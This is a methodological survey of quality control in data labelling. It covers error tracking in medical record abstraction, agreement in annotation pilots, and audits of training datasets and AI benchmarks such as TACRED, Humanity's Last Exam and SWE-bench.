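Few projects test their own quality controls in a controlled experiment, but some track their errors or agreement from one batch to the next. The most detailed tracking comes from medical record abstraction, in which staff follow a written guideline to enter facts from patient records into a research database. This is the type of fieldwork closest to labelling, because the record stays on file for a second person to code again and many entries depend on interpreting a nurse's or doctor's notes.

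### How ACT NOW checked its abstractors

In *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022) tracked the errors staff made in coding medical records throughout ACT NOW, a study of babies who went through opioid withdrawal after birth. Staff at 30 American sites coded the records of 1,808 babies, with 312 fields for each baby who received drug treatment and 172 for each of the others.

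*Training as an Intervention to Decrease Medical Record Abstraction Errors Multicenter Studies*, by Zozus, Young and Simon, describes the training of 69 abstractors. Before the work began, the coordinating centre set a maximum error rate of 4.93% and wrote a guideline on where to find each item in the record and where else to look if the usual place was empty. The trainees worked through an example case together and then coded two test cases alone. Of the trainees tested, 23% exceeded the maximum error rate on at least one test case.

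The checks then ran throughout the study:

1. After entering its first three cases, a site stopped work. A second abstractor at the site coded the same cases from the original records, without seeing the first abstractor's entries.
2. A program listed every difference between the two versions. Both abstractors then met the coordinating centre by video, looked up each disputed item in the record and decided whether the first abstractor had made an error.
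3. The centre sent the site its error rate, with a plan for correcting the errors and avoiding new ones.
4. A site within the limit went back to work and repeated the check on one randomly chosen case for every 25 it entered.
5. A site over the limit had to repeat the check on three more cases. If it failed again, both abstractors went through retraining and had to pass another check before continuing.

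Twelve of the 30 sites needed at least one repeat.

The checks covered 215 cases and produced 2,394 discrepancies, of which 573 were errors by the first abstractor. For the other discrepancies, the first abstractor's entry matched the record, so the second abstractor had presumably made a mistake or entered the same fact differently. Counting every discrepancy as a first abstractor's error would have made the first abstractors' error count about four times too high.

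Garza and colleagues reported error rates of 1.24% for all fields and 3.04% for filled fields. Their published counts give 1.17% for all fields, and they do not explain the difference. The rate for filled fields is much higher because abstractors had filled in fewer than 40% of the fields. Both rates are probably underestimates, since the meetings covered only discrepancies. If both abstractors followed the guideline to the wrong page of the record, their entries matched and were not reviewed.

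Correcting the errors found improved the dataset only slightly, because the unchecked cases contained about 4,200 more errors if their error rate was the same. But the error rate in filled fields fell by 0.51 percentage points with each successive check (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.88).

### What else could explain the fall

ACT NOW had no control group. Every site received the guideline, the training and the checks, so the separate effect of each on the error rate is unknown. The coordinating centre also revised the guideline substantially after the training, and again whenever a check showed that an ambiguous instruction had caused errors. Meanwhile, the abstractors were gaining experience, and they knew that someone would recheck their work.

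The set of sites also changed, because sites had an average of 60 cases each and only those with at least 150 reached the seventh and last check. This could lower the average error rate even if no site improved. Suppose large sites always make errors in 2% of filled fields and small sites in 4%. With equal numbers of each at the first check, the average is 3%. If only large sites reach the last check, the average there is 2%. Garza and colleagues fitted a line through the averages for the seven checks, which does not rule this out. They could have ruled it out by comparing each site with its own earlier results.

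The later averages also come from very little data. After the first check, a site normally contributed one case at a time, with about 88 filled fields. At an error rate of 3%, that is two or three errors per case, so a few more or fewer errors in the last checks could change the slope considerably.

Retraining is hard to judge for a different reason. Sites that fail a check have often been unlucky, so they tend to do better next time even if retraining has no effect (regression to the mean). For example, a site with a true error rate of 4% of filled fields would exceed the 4.93% limit on three average cases more than one time in six, if the limit applies to filled fields and errors are independent. It would then pass the repeat check more than four times in five without having changed anything.

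Garza and colleagues acknowledge that their results show an association and not a cause, but they go further in their conclusion and state that standardised training and continuous monitoring "can reduce error rates". That may well be true, but the study cannot separate the programme's effect from the effect of practice.

### Published studies as a control group

The same team had no control group, so it used earlier abstraction studies for comparison. In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled the error rates of those studies and got 6.57%. The ACT NOW error rates were 1.04% of all fields and 2.57% of filled fields, or 5.53 and 4.00 percentage points lower.

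These ACT NOW rates differ slightly from the 1.24% and 3.04% in the first paper because the two papers combined the sites differently. The first paper divided total errors by total fields, so sites with more checked fields counted for more. The companion paper calculated a rate for each site and pooled the rates by meta-analysis. If one site has 30 errors in 600 fields (5%) and another has 1 in 100 (1%), the first method gives 31 / 700 = 4.4%, while a plain average of the two rates gives 3%. Meta-analysis uses more complex weights than a plain average, but it can shift the result in the same way.

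The earlier studies are a poor control group for ACT NOW. Their error rates ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%, which suggests that they differed greatly in what they coded and how. The literature review used for the comparison, *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* (2025), covers papers published between 1978 and 2008, when many hospitals still kept records on paper. ACT NOW's abstractors worked from electronic records of babies born in 2016 and 2017.

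Studies also count errors differently, as Garza and colleagues acknowledge. If ACT NOW had counted every discrepancy as an error, its rate would have been 4.9% of all fields or 12.7% of filled ones. The second figure is nearly twice the pooled rate from the literature, so the choice of definition could reverse the comparison.

### Two other abstraction projects

At the end of 2008, a stroke registry in Houston introduced stricter procedures, including abstractor training, reliability tests and formal data cleaning. In *The University of Texas Houston Stroke Registry (UTHSR)*, Rahbar, Gonzales and colleagues (2013) compared 115 records from before and after the change with a version settled by experts.

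| Year | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.8% | 3.9–5.7% |
| 2009 | 2.3% | 1.7–3.0% |
| 2010 | 4.6% | 3.8–5.5% |
| 2011 | 2.2% | 1.6–2.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the fall from 4.8% to 2.2%. If the study had ended a year earlier, it would have found no significant change. Rahbar and colleagues attribute the rise in 2010 partly to two new abstractors joining. The registry trains its abstractors with a codebook and practice on old records, so if this explanation is right, the training did not fully make up for inexperience.

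*Field methods in medical record abstraction* (Cook, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of heart-attack patients in which abstractors had to match the lead abstractor on 95% of items before they could start. Overall agreement stayed at 95–96% in the initial round and two later ones, since the strict entrance test left little room for improvement. The checks did identify one abstractor who scored very low. She received more training and closer monitoring, and the lead abstractor redid all of her records.

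### Labelling pilots in which agreement rose

Labelling projects often report a similar sequence from their pilots, but they usually track agreement instead of errors. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports one of the largest rises in agreement. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine because she wants to have children leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. Three students labelled four sets of tweets and discussed each set before starting the next.

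Krippendorff's alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.018 on the first set, little better than chance. The researchers then required annotators to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. Before the third set, they also defined which political claims counted. Alpha on the third set rose to 0.454.

On the fourth set, agreement fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk blame one annotator, whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set. But this annotator agreed well with one of the others on the fourth set (kappa 0.746), so most of the disagreement must have involved the remaining student. The fall may also be due to chance, because each set had only 36 or 40 tweets. With 40 items and two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.5 between two annotators has a margin of error of about ±0.27. The rise over the first three sets was large enough that chance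 probably doesn't explain all of it.

Agreement between labellers rose in a project on drug treatments, which reported no change to its guidelines. Luo, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations*, asked two graduate students to mark the conditions under which a drug works against a disease, such as the dose or the patient's age. The students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200. One of the researchers settled their disagreements, and the students saw the corrected answers before the next batch. Agreement was 61% at first and 86% in the final batch.

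This figure is not corrected for chance, and the paper does not explain how it treats marked phrases that partly overlap. If the guidelines did stay the same, the 25-point rise came from feedback, practice or easier abstracts. A project that had rewritten its guidelines between the two batches would probably have attributed the rise to the new guidelines.

### When the team changes

Pastor and Oostdijk's main project shows how much agreement can vary under a fixed protocol. Five annotators, who had passed a qualification task and attended training, labelled batches of about 185 tweets. The guidelines did not change after an initial reference set. The table gives alpha in the remaining batches for three labels (unstated premise, unstated conclusion or neither).

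| Annotators | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.54 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.22, 0.28 |

Alpha differed by 0.53 between the best and worst batches. In the pilot, alpha for the same three labels had risen by only 0.31, from 0.100 to 0.412. Even with the same three people, alpha varied by 0.22 from one batch to another.

A change of team can also hide the effect of a new rule. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether news articles and Reddit posts stigmatised people with mental health conditions. In the second round, all three agreed on 62% of the texts. For the third round, the researchers added a rule for telling texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it, and agreement fell to 39%.

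A new annotator had also replaced one of the three, so the lower agreement after the rule does not show that the rule made matters worse. The two who stayed agreed on 68% of texts before the rule and 69% after it, so the rule had no visible effect on their agreement. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of texts, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. Given those rates, the new annotator could not have agreed with either colleague on more than about 63% of texts.

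The newcomer had the written rule but had not taken part in the earlier rounds. This resembles the customer-service study by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who had only read the guidelines agreed much less than those who had helped write them. One newcomer is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the experienced annotators shared an understanding that was missing from the written rule.

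### One rewritten section

A pilot on English learners' mistakes comes closest to isolating the effect of the protocol. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025), two annotators chose one of 81 tags for each mistake and highlighted the words that a teacher's comment should cover. They also judged whether the mistake broke a general rule, and whether their suggested correction was direct or only a hint. They discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines after each batch, and rewrote most of the section on highlighting after the first one.

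| Decision | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tag | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| Highlighted words | 18% | 52% | 54% |
| General rule or not | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Direct correction or hint | 62% | 70% | 80% |

Agreement on all four decisions rose between the first two batches, by 33 percentage points for highlighting and by 4 to 8 points for the other three. The same two people made all four decisions about the same sentences, so practice or easier sentences should have helped the other decisions too. If agreement on highlighting would otherwise have risen about as much as agreement on the others, about 27 points of its rise came from the rewritten section and the discussion of it.

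This estimate is rough. Highlighting started much lower, so it had more room to improve, and the researchers also updated other parts of the guidelines. Both annotators co-authored the paper, so they knew what the new text was meant to achieve. Which words to highlight is also unusually easy to settle with a rule. In "put down the fire", a learner's mistake for "put out the fire", annotators could reasonably highlight either "down" or "put down" until the guidelines specify one. A rewritten section may help less when the answer depends on judgement.

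### Agreement that rises without accuracy

None of these four pilots tested whether the labels became more accurate. Discussion between batches or corrections from a single researcher can teach annotators to make the same mistakes. In the drug project, the students would have agreed more after learning the researcher's habits, whether or not those habits were sound.

Two abstractors for the Houston registry coded the same 30 records and agreed completely on which patients had gone home from hospital, for a kappa of 1. According to Rahbar and colleagues' experts, both were wrong about the same two patients.

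Comparing rounds is even harder when the items change. Baes and colleagues started with random texts, most of which contained no stigma. They later used an AI model to find texts more likely to contain it, and for the last round they chose texts on which three models disagreed. This gave the dataset more useful examples, but a fall in agreement could simply mean that the texts had become harder.

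### A design that would separate the explanations

A project could find out why agreement between its labellers rose by planning a comparison before the pilot starts. It would first set aside a random sample of 200 items and ask independent experts to label them. It would then run the pilot as usual, with discussions and revisions, and keep a copy of the first version of the protocol.

Afterwards it would recruit new annotators and randomly give each one either the first or the final version. The new annotators would label the 200 reserved items, and the pilot team would label the same items using the final version. Since everyone would label the same items, differences in difficulty could not explain the results. The table shows one possible outcome for a yes/no label.

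| Annotators | Protocol | Accuracy | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | First version | 80% | 68% |
| Newcomers | Final version | 88% | 79% |
| Pilot team | Final version | 88% | 92% |

In this example, the better text raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The pilot team's extra experience raised agreement by 13 points but made the team no more accurate than newcomers with the same text, so the team had gained shared habits. Any two of its members would both be wrong on 8% of items, compared with about 1.4% for two newcomers who make independent errors.

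If newcomers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the comparison would need about ten people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. At 10 cents a label, their 4,000 labels would cost $400, plus the experts' time. For the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference, it would need about 36 people per version.

The experts should work without the protocol under test, so they don't repeat its mistakes. If the protocol defines the right answer, the project can measure only how closely newcomers follow the intended definition.

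A project with many sites could test feedback in a similar way. In a study like ACT NOW, every site would re-code cases from the start, but a random half would receive no results or retraining until they had entered, say, 75 cases. If errors fell faster at the sites that received feedback from the start, the difference would show its effect, whereas an equal fall in both halves would more likely be due to practice. The sites that waited could correct their errors afterwards.

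## Audits of finished training and evaluation datasets

An audit can show how many errors the other controls let through. If the auditors also correct the labels, they can rescore AI models to see how much the errors distorted the results.

### Random samples and ranked suspects

Checking a random sample gives an estimate of a dataset's error rate but finds few errors, so many audits start with the items most likely to be wrong. This finds more errors per hour, but the error rate among these items can't be used as an estimate for the rest of the dataset.

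Auditors often suspect a label is wrong when AI models disagree with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question in its statistics exams where at most one model's answer matched the key. It found that two of the 25 answers in the key to a high-school exam were wrong. The other questions it reviewed were hard, or depended on an image or another question. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical version of this check, which ranks questions by unusual patterns in models' right and wrong answers. Across nine benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed.

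Confident learning, a method published by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang in 2021, applies the same idea to labelled datasets:

1. Divide the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and have it predict the labels in the fifth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label on items that carry it. If photographs labelled "robin" get an average probability of 0.8 for "robin", the threshold is 0.8. Separate thresholds allow for labels that the model is generally less sure about.
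3. Find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold for each item, and take the most probable of them as the likely label. Set aside items with no such label.
4. Count the items in a table of existing labels against likely ones. Those where the two differ are the suspects.
5. Scale each row up to the full number of items with that label, to estimate the total number of errors.
6. Rank the suspects, for example by how improbable the model finds the existing label, and have people check them.

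A hypothetical set of 1,000 bird photographs might give these counts:

| Existing label | Likely robin | Likely other | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 72 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| Other | 12 | 588 | 300 | 900 |

The 8 and the 12 are suspected errors. Scaling up gives an estimated 8/80 × 100 = 10 errors among the robins and 12/600 × 900 = 18 among the others, a total of 28, or 2.8% of the dataset.

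The method is much better at finding random errors than errors that annotators share. If annotators have labelled every young robin "other", a model trained on four parts of the data learns to do the same, and its predictions match the wrong labels in the fifth.

### The first large audits

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. Crowdworkers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors they checked. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled images, larger models tended to reproduce the annotators' mistakes more often than smaller ones, so correcting the labels improved the smaller models' scores relative to the larger models'.

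Other audits of the period found higher rates. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites error estimates of 5.8% for the photographs in ImageNet and 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, the news text with marked names. The re-annotation project MMLU-Redux found errors in 6.49% of items in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

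These error rates alone do not show how many errors a better protocol would have prevented. A photograph with the wrong label looks the same whether the annotator was in a hurry, didn't know the species or followed a bad rule. Auditors need the original instructions, and preferably several annotators' separate answers, to tell these causes apart.

### Relabelling TACRED

TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 sentences, is one of the few datasets where auditors traced many of the problems to the original labelling task. Each sentence has two marked phrases, such as a person and a city, and MTurk workers chose the relation between them or "no relation". The dataset's creators checked 300 random labels and judged 93.3% correct, which implies an error rate of about 4% to 10% across the dataset.

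Later checks were much less favourable. In 2020, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig rechecked the 5,000 sentences that 49 models most often got wrong, and found that more than half had the wrong label. For *Re-TACRED* (2021), Stoica, Platanios and Poczos had crowdworkers relabel the whole dataset. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, far more than sampling error in the first check could explain.

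Stoica and colleagues found two main faults in the original task. First, annotators saw only the relations that suited the recorded types of the two phrases, and in a sample of 1,000 sentences about 5% had a wrong type. In one sentence, the Thomas More Law Center was recorded as a person, so the annotator had no correct relation to choose.

The second fault was unclear definitions. "He is a native of Potomac" could count as a place of birth or a place of residence. Annotators also had to distinguish subsidiaries from organisations that had voluntarily joined another, which sometimes required an internet search. In nearly 10% of sentences, both phrases referred to the same person, as in "Holly" and "her", and the guidelines were ambiguous about how to label them.

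For the relabelling, Stoica and colleagues added a "wrong types" option and showed at most nine relations at a time. They also rewrote the problematic definitions. They made "native" always refer to birth, merged the two relations between organisations into one, and gave "Holly" and "her" an identity label.

They controlled the work with a procedure similar to gated instruction. Workers needed 500 approved tasks, a 95% approval rate and a perfect score on a qualification test that included the definitions. The relations were divided into eight groups, each with its own test. Some workers passed and then clicked at random, so one sentence in five was a gold item, and the project rejected the work of anyone whose accuracy on these was 80% or lower. This removed about 10% of annotators. Agreement, measured by a multi-annotator version of kappa, was 0.77, compared with 0.54 in the original dataset.

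Stoica and colleagues changed 23.9% of the labels and call all the original labels they replaced incorrect, but many of those were correct under the old definitions or had no clear answer. The new identity label alone could account for up to about 10 of the 23.9 percentage points.

The same problem affects the model scores. Stoica and colleagues retrained three models on the new labels, and F1 rose by an average of 14.3 points. They also ran a more informative test, using only the relations whose definitions had not changed.

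| Model | All relations, old → new labels | Unchanged relations, old labels | Unchanged relations, new test labels only | Unchanged relations, new training and test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 66.2 → 79.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| C-GCN | 66.3 → 80.3 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| SpanBERT | 69.7 → 85.3 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 84.9 |

For these relations, correcting the test labels raised scores by 2 to 4 points, and correcting the training labels added another 3 to 6. Even these gains may be too high, because Stoica and colleagues had removed about 13% of the sentences as ambiguous, which made the test easier. The three models stayed in the same order, but the gap between the top two grew from almost nothing to 0.9 points with the new labels.

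A better protocol and a pilot could have prevented many of TACRED's problems, since the menu and definitions would have misled even careful annotators. Stoica and colleagues did not count errors by cause, so the exact share that was preventable is unknown. Some of the original annotators probably also clicked at random, which better definitions would not have prevented.

### Humanity's Last Exam

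Many current benchmarks are so difficult that auditors need expert knowledge to spot an error. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions across many academic fields, each with an answer and a written solution. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had outside experts review every question and compared the official answers with repeated attempts by AI models. Internal experts made the final decisions, approving 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

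Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, so they don't show that 46% of the official answers were wrong. The table compares models' accuracy on text-only questions before and after the audit. The last two columns cover questions where the auditors changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
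|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The scores can be used to estimate how many questions had a fault that mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 10/38, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

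The ranking stayed almost the same on the full test, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions. Some of the gains may come from the audit method. The auditors treated models' answers as evidence, and a correction that brings the official answer closer to the answers models tend to give will raise their scores, even if the correction is wrong. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

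In every field that the auditors revised, most faulty answers were simply incorrect, which suggests that the people who wrote the questions lacked expertise or were careless. Some questions were also unclear, such as one about how often a model would accept words drafted by an identical model. The official answer was less than always, because hardware introduces small rounding differences. The auditors changed it to always, which is correct in theory. The question's writer could have prevented the dispute by stating whether to ignore hardware effects.

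Requiring question writers to write out their solutions may help prevent errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where this exposed mistakes in several questions before release. But the HLE questions came with solutions too, and among the questions the auditors didn't approve at first, more solutions were invalid than valid. A written solution seems to help only if someone competent reads it critically.

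The 689 uncertain questions also show the limits of the auditors' knowledge. In engineering and the humanities, the auditors could neither confirm nor reject most of the answers they had not initially approved.

### Coding benchmarks

In many coding benchmarks, hidden tests take the place of labels. An AI model reads a description of a problem in a real program and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. The tests usually come from the programmer who originally fixed the problem and may reject other valid fixes.

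SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks. Three experts reviewed each task before release to exclude faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned.

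The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard for a model. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The true rate could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

The faults can also favour models whose training data included the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its written reasoning included details from the program's published release notes. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore score higher than one that writes an equally good fix of its own.

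OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks faulty (27.4% of all 731), and engineers judged 249 faulty (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both percentages exclude any faulty tasks among them.

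*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure is larger because the paper defines a fault more broadly. About half of the 480 tasks had problems mainly with the grading software or the computer environment. Without them, the share is 32%. Dan and colleagues do not estimate how many faults were preventable, but their descriptions allow a rough judgement.

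| Main fault | Tasks | Could a better protocol for task writers have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Often, by requiring writers to state every behaviour that is tested |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Probably, if someone had tried the task from the text alone |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Probably, with a rule to describe behaviour and not code |
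| Tests miss part of the task or check incidental details | 34 | Only if the protocol had also required new tests |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 247 | Mostly not, since these are technical faults |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | Unclear |

Most repairs of unstated requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list. SWE-Bench Pro already had requirements written by people, so asking for them was not enough to prevent these omissions. Dan and colleagues also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write a fix from the revised instructions, and they went ahead with the revision only if the fix passed. Like a pilot of a labelling protocol, this test shows whether the instructions are sufficient for someone who doesn't know the answer.

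Even long review before release can leave many faults. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, received an average of three hours of human review each, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*. Buchanan, Linderman and Re nevertheless found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*). Review before release cannot catch some faults of this kind because they arise later, when outside software that a task relies on changes.

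### Effects on scores and rankings

When Buchanan and colleagues corrected the Terminal-Bench tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

Corrections may have changed the ranking on SWE-bench Verified much more. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two AI models to find tasks whose tests were too strict. One of the models then loosened the tests, and the researchers reran 2,186 rejected fixes from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard, of which 61% passed. If all the fixes that passed were correct, each system would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places.

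These figures are upper limits, because a looser test may also accept wrong fixes. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge considered too strict, and 29% of the rejected fixes passed the loosened versions. Five tasks accounted for most of these passes. In four of them, the fixes that Aggarwal and Hu inspected missed a case closely related to the reported problem.

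Other tests are too lenient, so correcting them lowers scores. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 7.6% of accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro did not meet the task's requirements. Rejecting them reduced the success rate from 80.5% to 74.4% on Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on Pro. An audit that checks only failed answers will miss these errors and make models appear better than they are.

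Graders can also make random errors. MCP-Atlas, another benchmark for AI agents, uses an AI model as its judge. In an audit of 500 of its tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found 72 where the judge changed its verdict when it received the same answer again.

### ListQA and the errors that auditors share

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) shows how few errors an audit may find after thorough checking. The dataset has 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs for which a singer received a particular nomination. Forty-four annotators wrote the questions and answers from Wikipedia tables, after two pilot rounds.

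A second annotator then checked every question. Of those submitted, 39% passed without comment, 51% needed minor corrections and the project discarded 10%. At least one more reviewer checked each correction. Finally, auditors compared 481 answers with their source tables and found 8 errors, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). At that rate, about 150 of the 9,045 questions are still faulty.

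Most of the eight errors came from ambiguous questions, so a clearer rule for phrasing questions might have prevented some of them. The study can't show whether the pilots, the guidelines or the second check kept the error rate low, because all three applied to every question. Only 10% of the problems raised in the second check were factual errors. Most concerned spelling, wording or format.

The auditors used the same Wikipedia tables as the annotators. If a table omits a nomination, the annotator, the reviewer and the auditor will all accept the incomplete list. The 1.7% is therefore the rate of disagreement with Wikipedia, which may differ from the rate of factual errors.

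*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, reports that its auditors assumed the source facts were correct. They found one problem in 150 items, which is good evidence that the texts followed the intended design, but the audit did not test whether the facts in them were true.

Finding a shared error usually requires a different kind of check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) examined mathematical statements translated into a formal language for computers, testing the translations with numbers as well as reading them. In one dataset, this check flagged 41 translations labelled "correct", and expert review found real defects in all 41. In another dataset, 8 of 12 flags were justified, and the other four came from faults in the checking program.

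A computer check is not independent if it uses the same logic that produced the answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found errors in benchmarks where the process that generated the reference answers and the one that replayed them made the same mistake. Other checks don't test what they are meant to test. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether formatting changes affected models' scores. On two benchmarks, none of the changes reached the program that produced the scores, so a finding of "no effect" would have been meaningless.

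### AI models as error finders

AI models have made large audits much cheaper. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them. The researchers reviewed 56 of these reports by hand, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the reports, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault, but the 56 came from only 12 benchmarks.

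The model also missed faults. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, or 17 counting partial matches. Removing the tasks that the auditor flagged raised average scores by nearly 10% on two benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the flags were right, because removing any set of hard tasks would also raise scores.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models each reported between 43 and 114 possible problems in 50 biology tasks. Experts had revised 17 of these tasks to fix 24 problems. Some of the extra findings may be real faults that the experts overlooked, but someone has to read them all to find out.

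A model can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested an AI agent on faults that the makers of coding benchmarks had acknowledged. The agent identified the actual fault in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success would have overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

Results were better when Aggarwal and Hu looked for only one kind of fault, tests that are too strict. Their two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately, and a task counted as flagged only if both objected. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. GPT alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18%. Claude alone did as well as the pair, so adding GPT brought no visible benefit. These were all clear cases, and accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower.

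Auditors can reduce false alarms further by requiring a demonstration of each reported error. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), AI agents audited 2,265 tasks from the training set SWE-Gym. The agents could report a test as overly strict only if they wrote an alternative fix that the test rejected. They did so for 1,091 tasks (48%), and two families of models agreed on 963 of them. A demonstration proves that the test rejects the fix, but an AI model still judged whether the fix was valid.

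In the last round of audits of SWE-Bench Pro by Dan and colleagues, AI flagged 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. Claims that the instructions gave away the solution were the least reliable. The engineers' review took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task.

False alarms matter most when a dataset has few errors. Suppose a checker catches 89% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct items. In 1,000 items with 230 errors, it finds 205 errors and raises 31 false alarms. If only 20 items are wrong, it finds 18 and raises 39 false alarms, so about two in three flags are mistaken. Reviewing those 57 flags might take a few minutes if the items are bird photographs, but it would take 114 hours if each item needed two hours.

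## Written instructions for judgements with no single right answer

An audit needs a right answer to compare each label with, but some tasks don't have one. People disagree about whether a post is offensive, or which of two AI answers is better. AI developers collect large numbers of these choices between answers, known as preference data, and train models to produce the kind of answer people chose. When two annotators disagree on such a task, one of them may have made a mistake, the item may be ambiguous, or they may hold different views.

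*From Ground Truth to Measurement* illustrates this with remarks that annotators mark as offensive or not. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be praise or sarcasm, so the same person might answer differently on different days. "You're being ridiculous" is clear enough, but one person may find it offensive every time and another never. The paper's basic model gives each item a single true label. To allow for lasting differences of view, it also gives each annotator a true label of their own:

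μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared reading of item j, and δᵢⱼ is how far annotator i's considered view differs from it. An error is a label that does not express the annotator's own view. Better instructions can reduce slips and settle ambiguities, but whether they should override people's views depends on what the labels are for.

### Recording views or applying one standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a project should choose between two aims. Descriptive labelling records what the annotators think, like a survey. Prescriptive labelling requires them to apply one standard, set out in the protocol, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs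 prescriptive ones.

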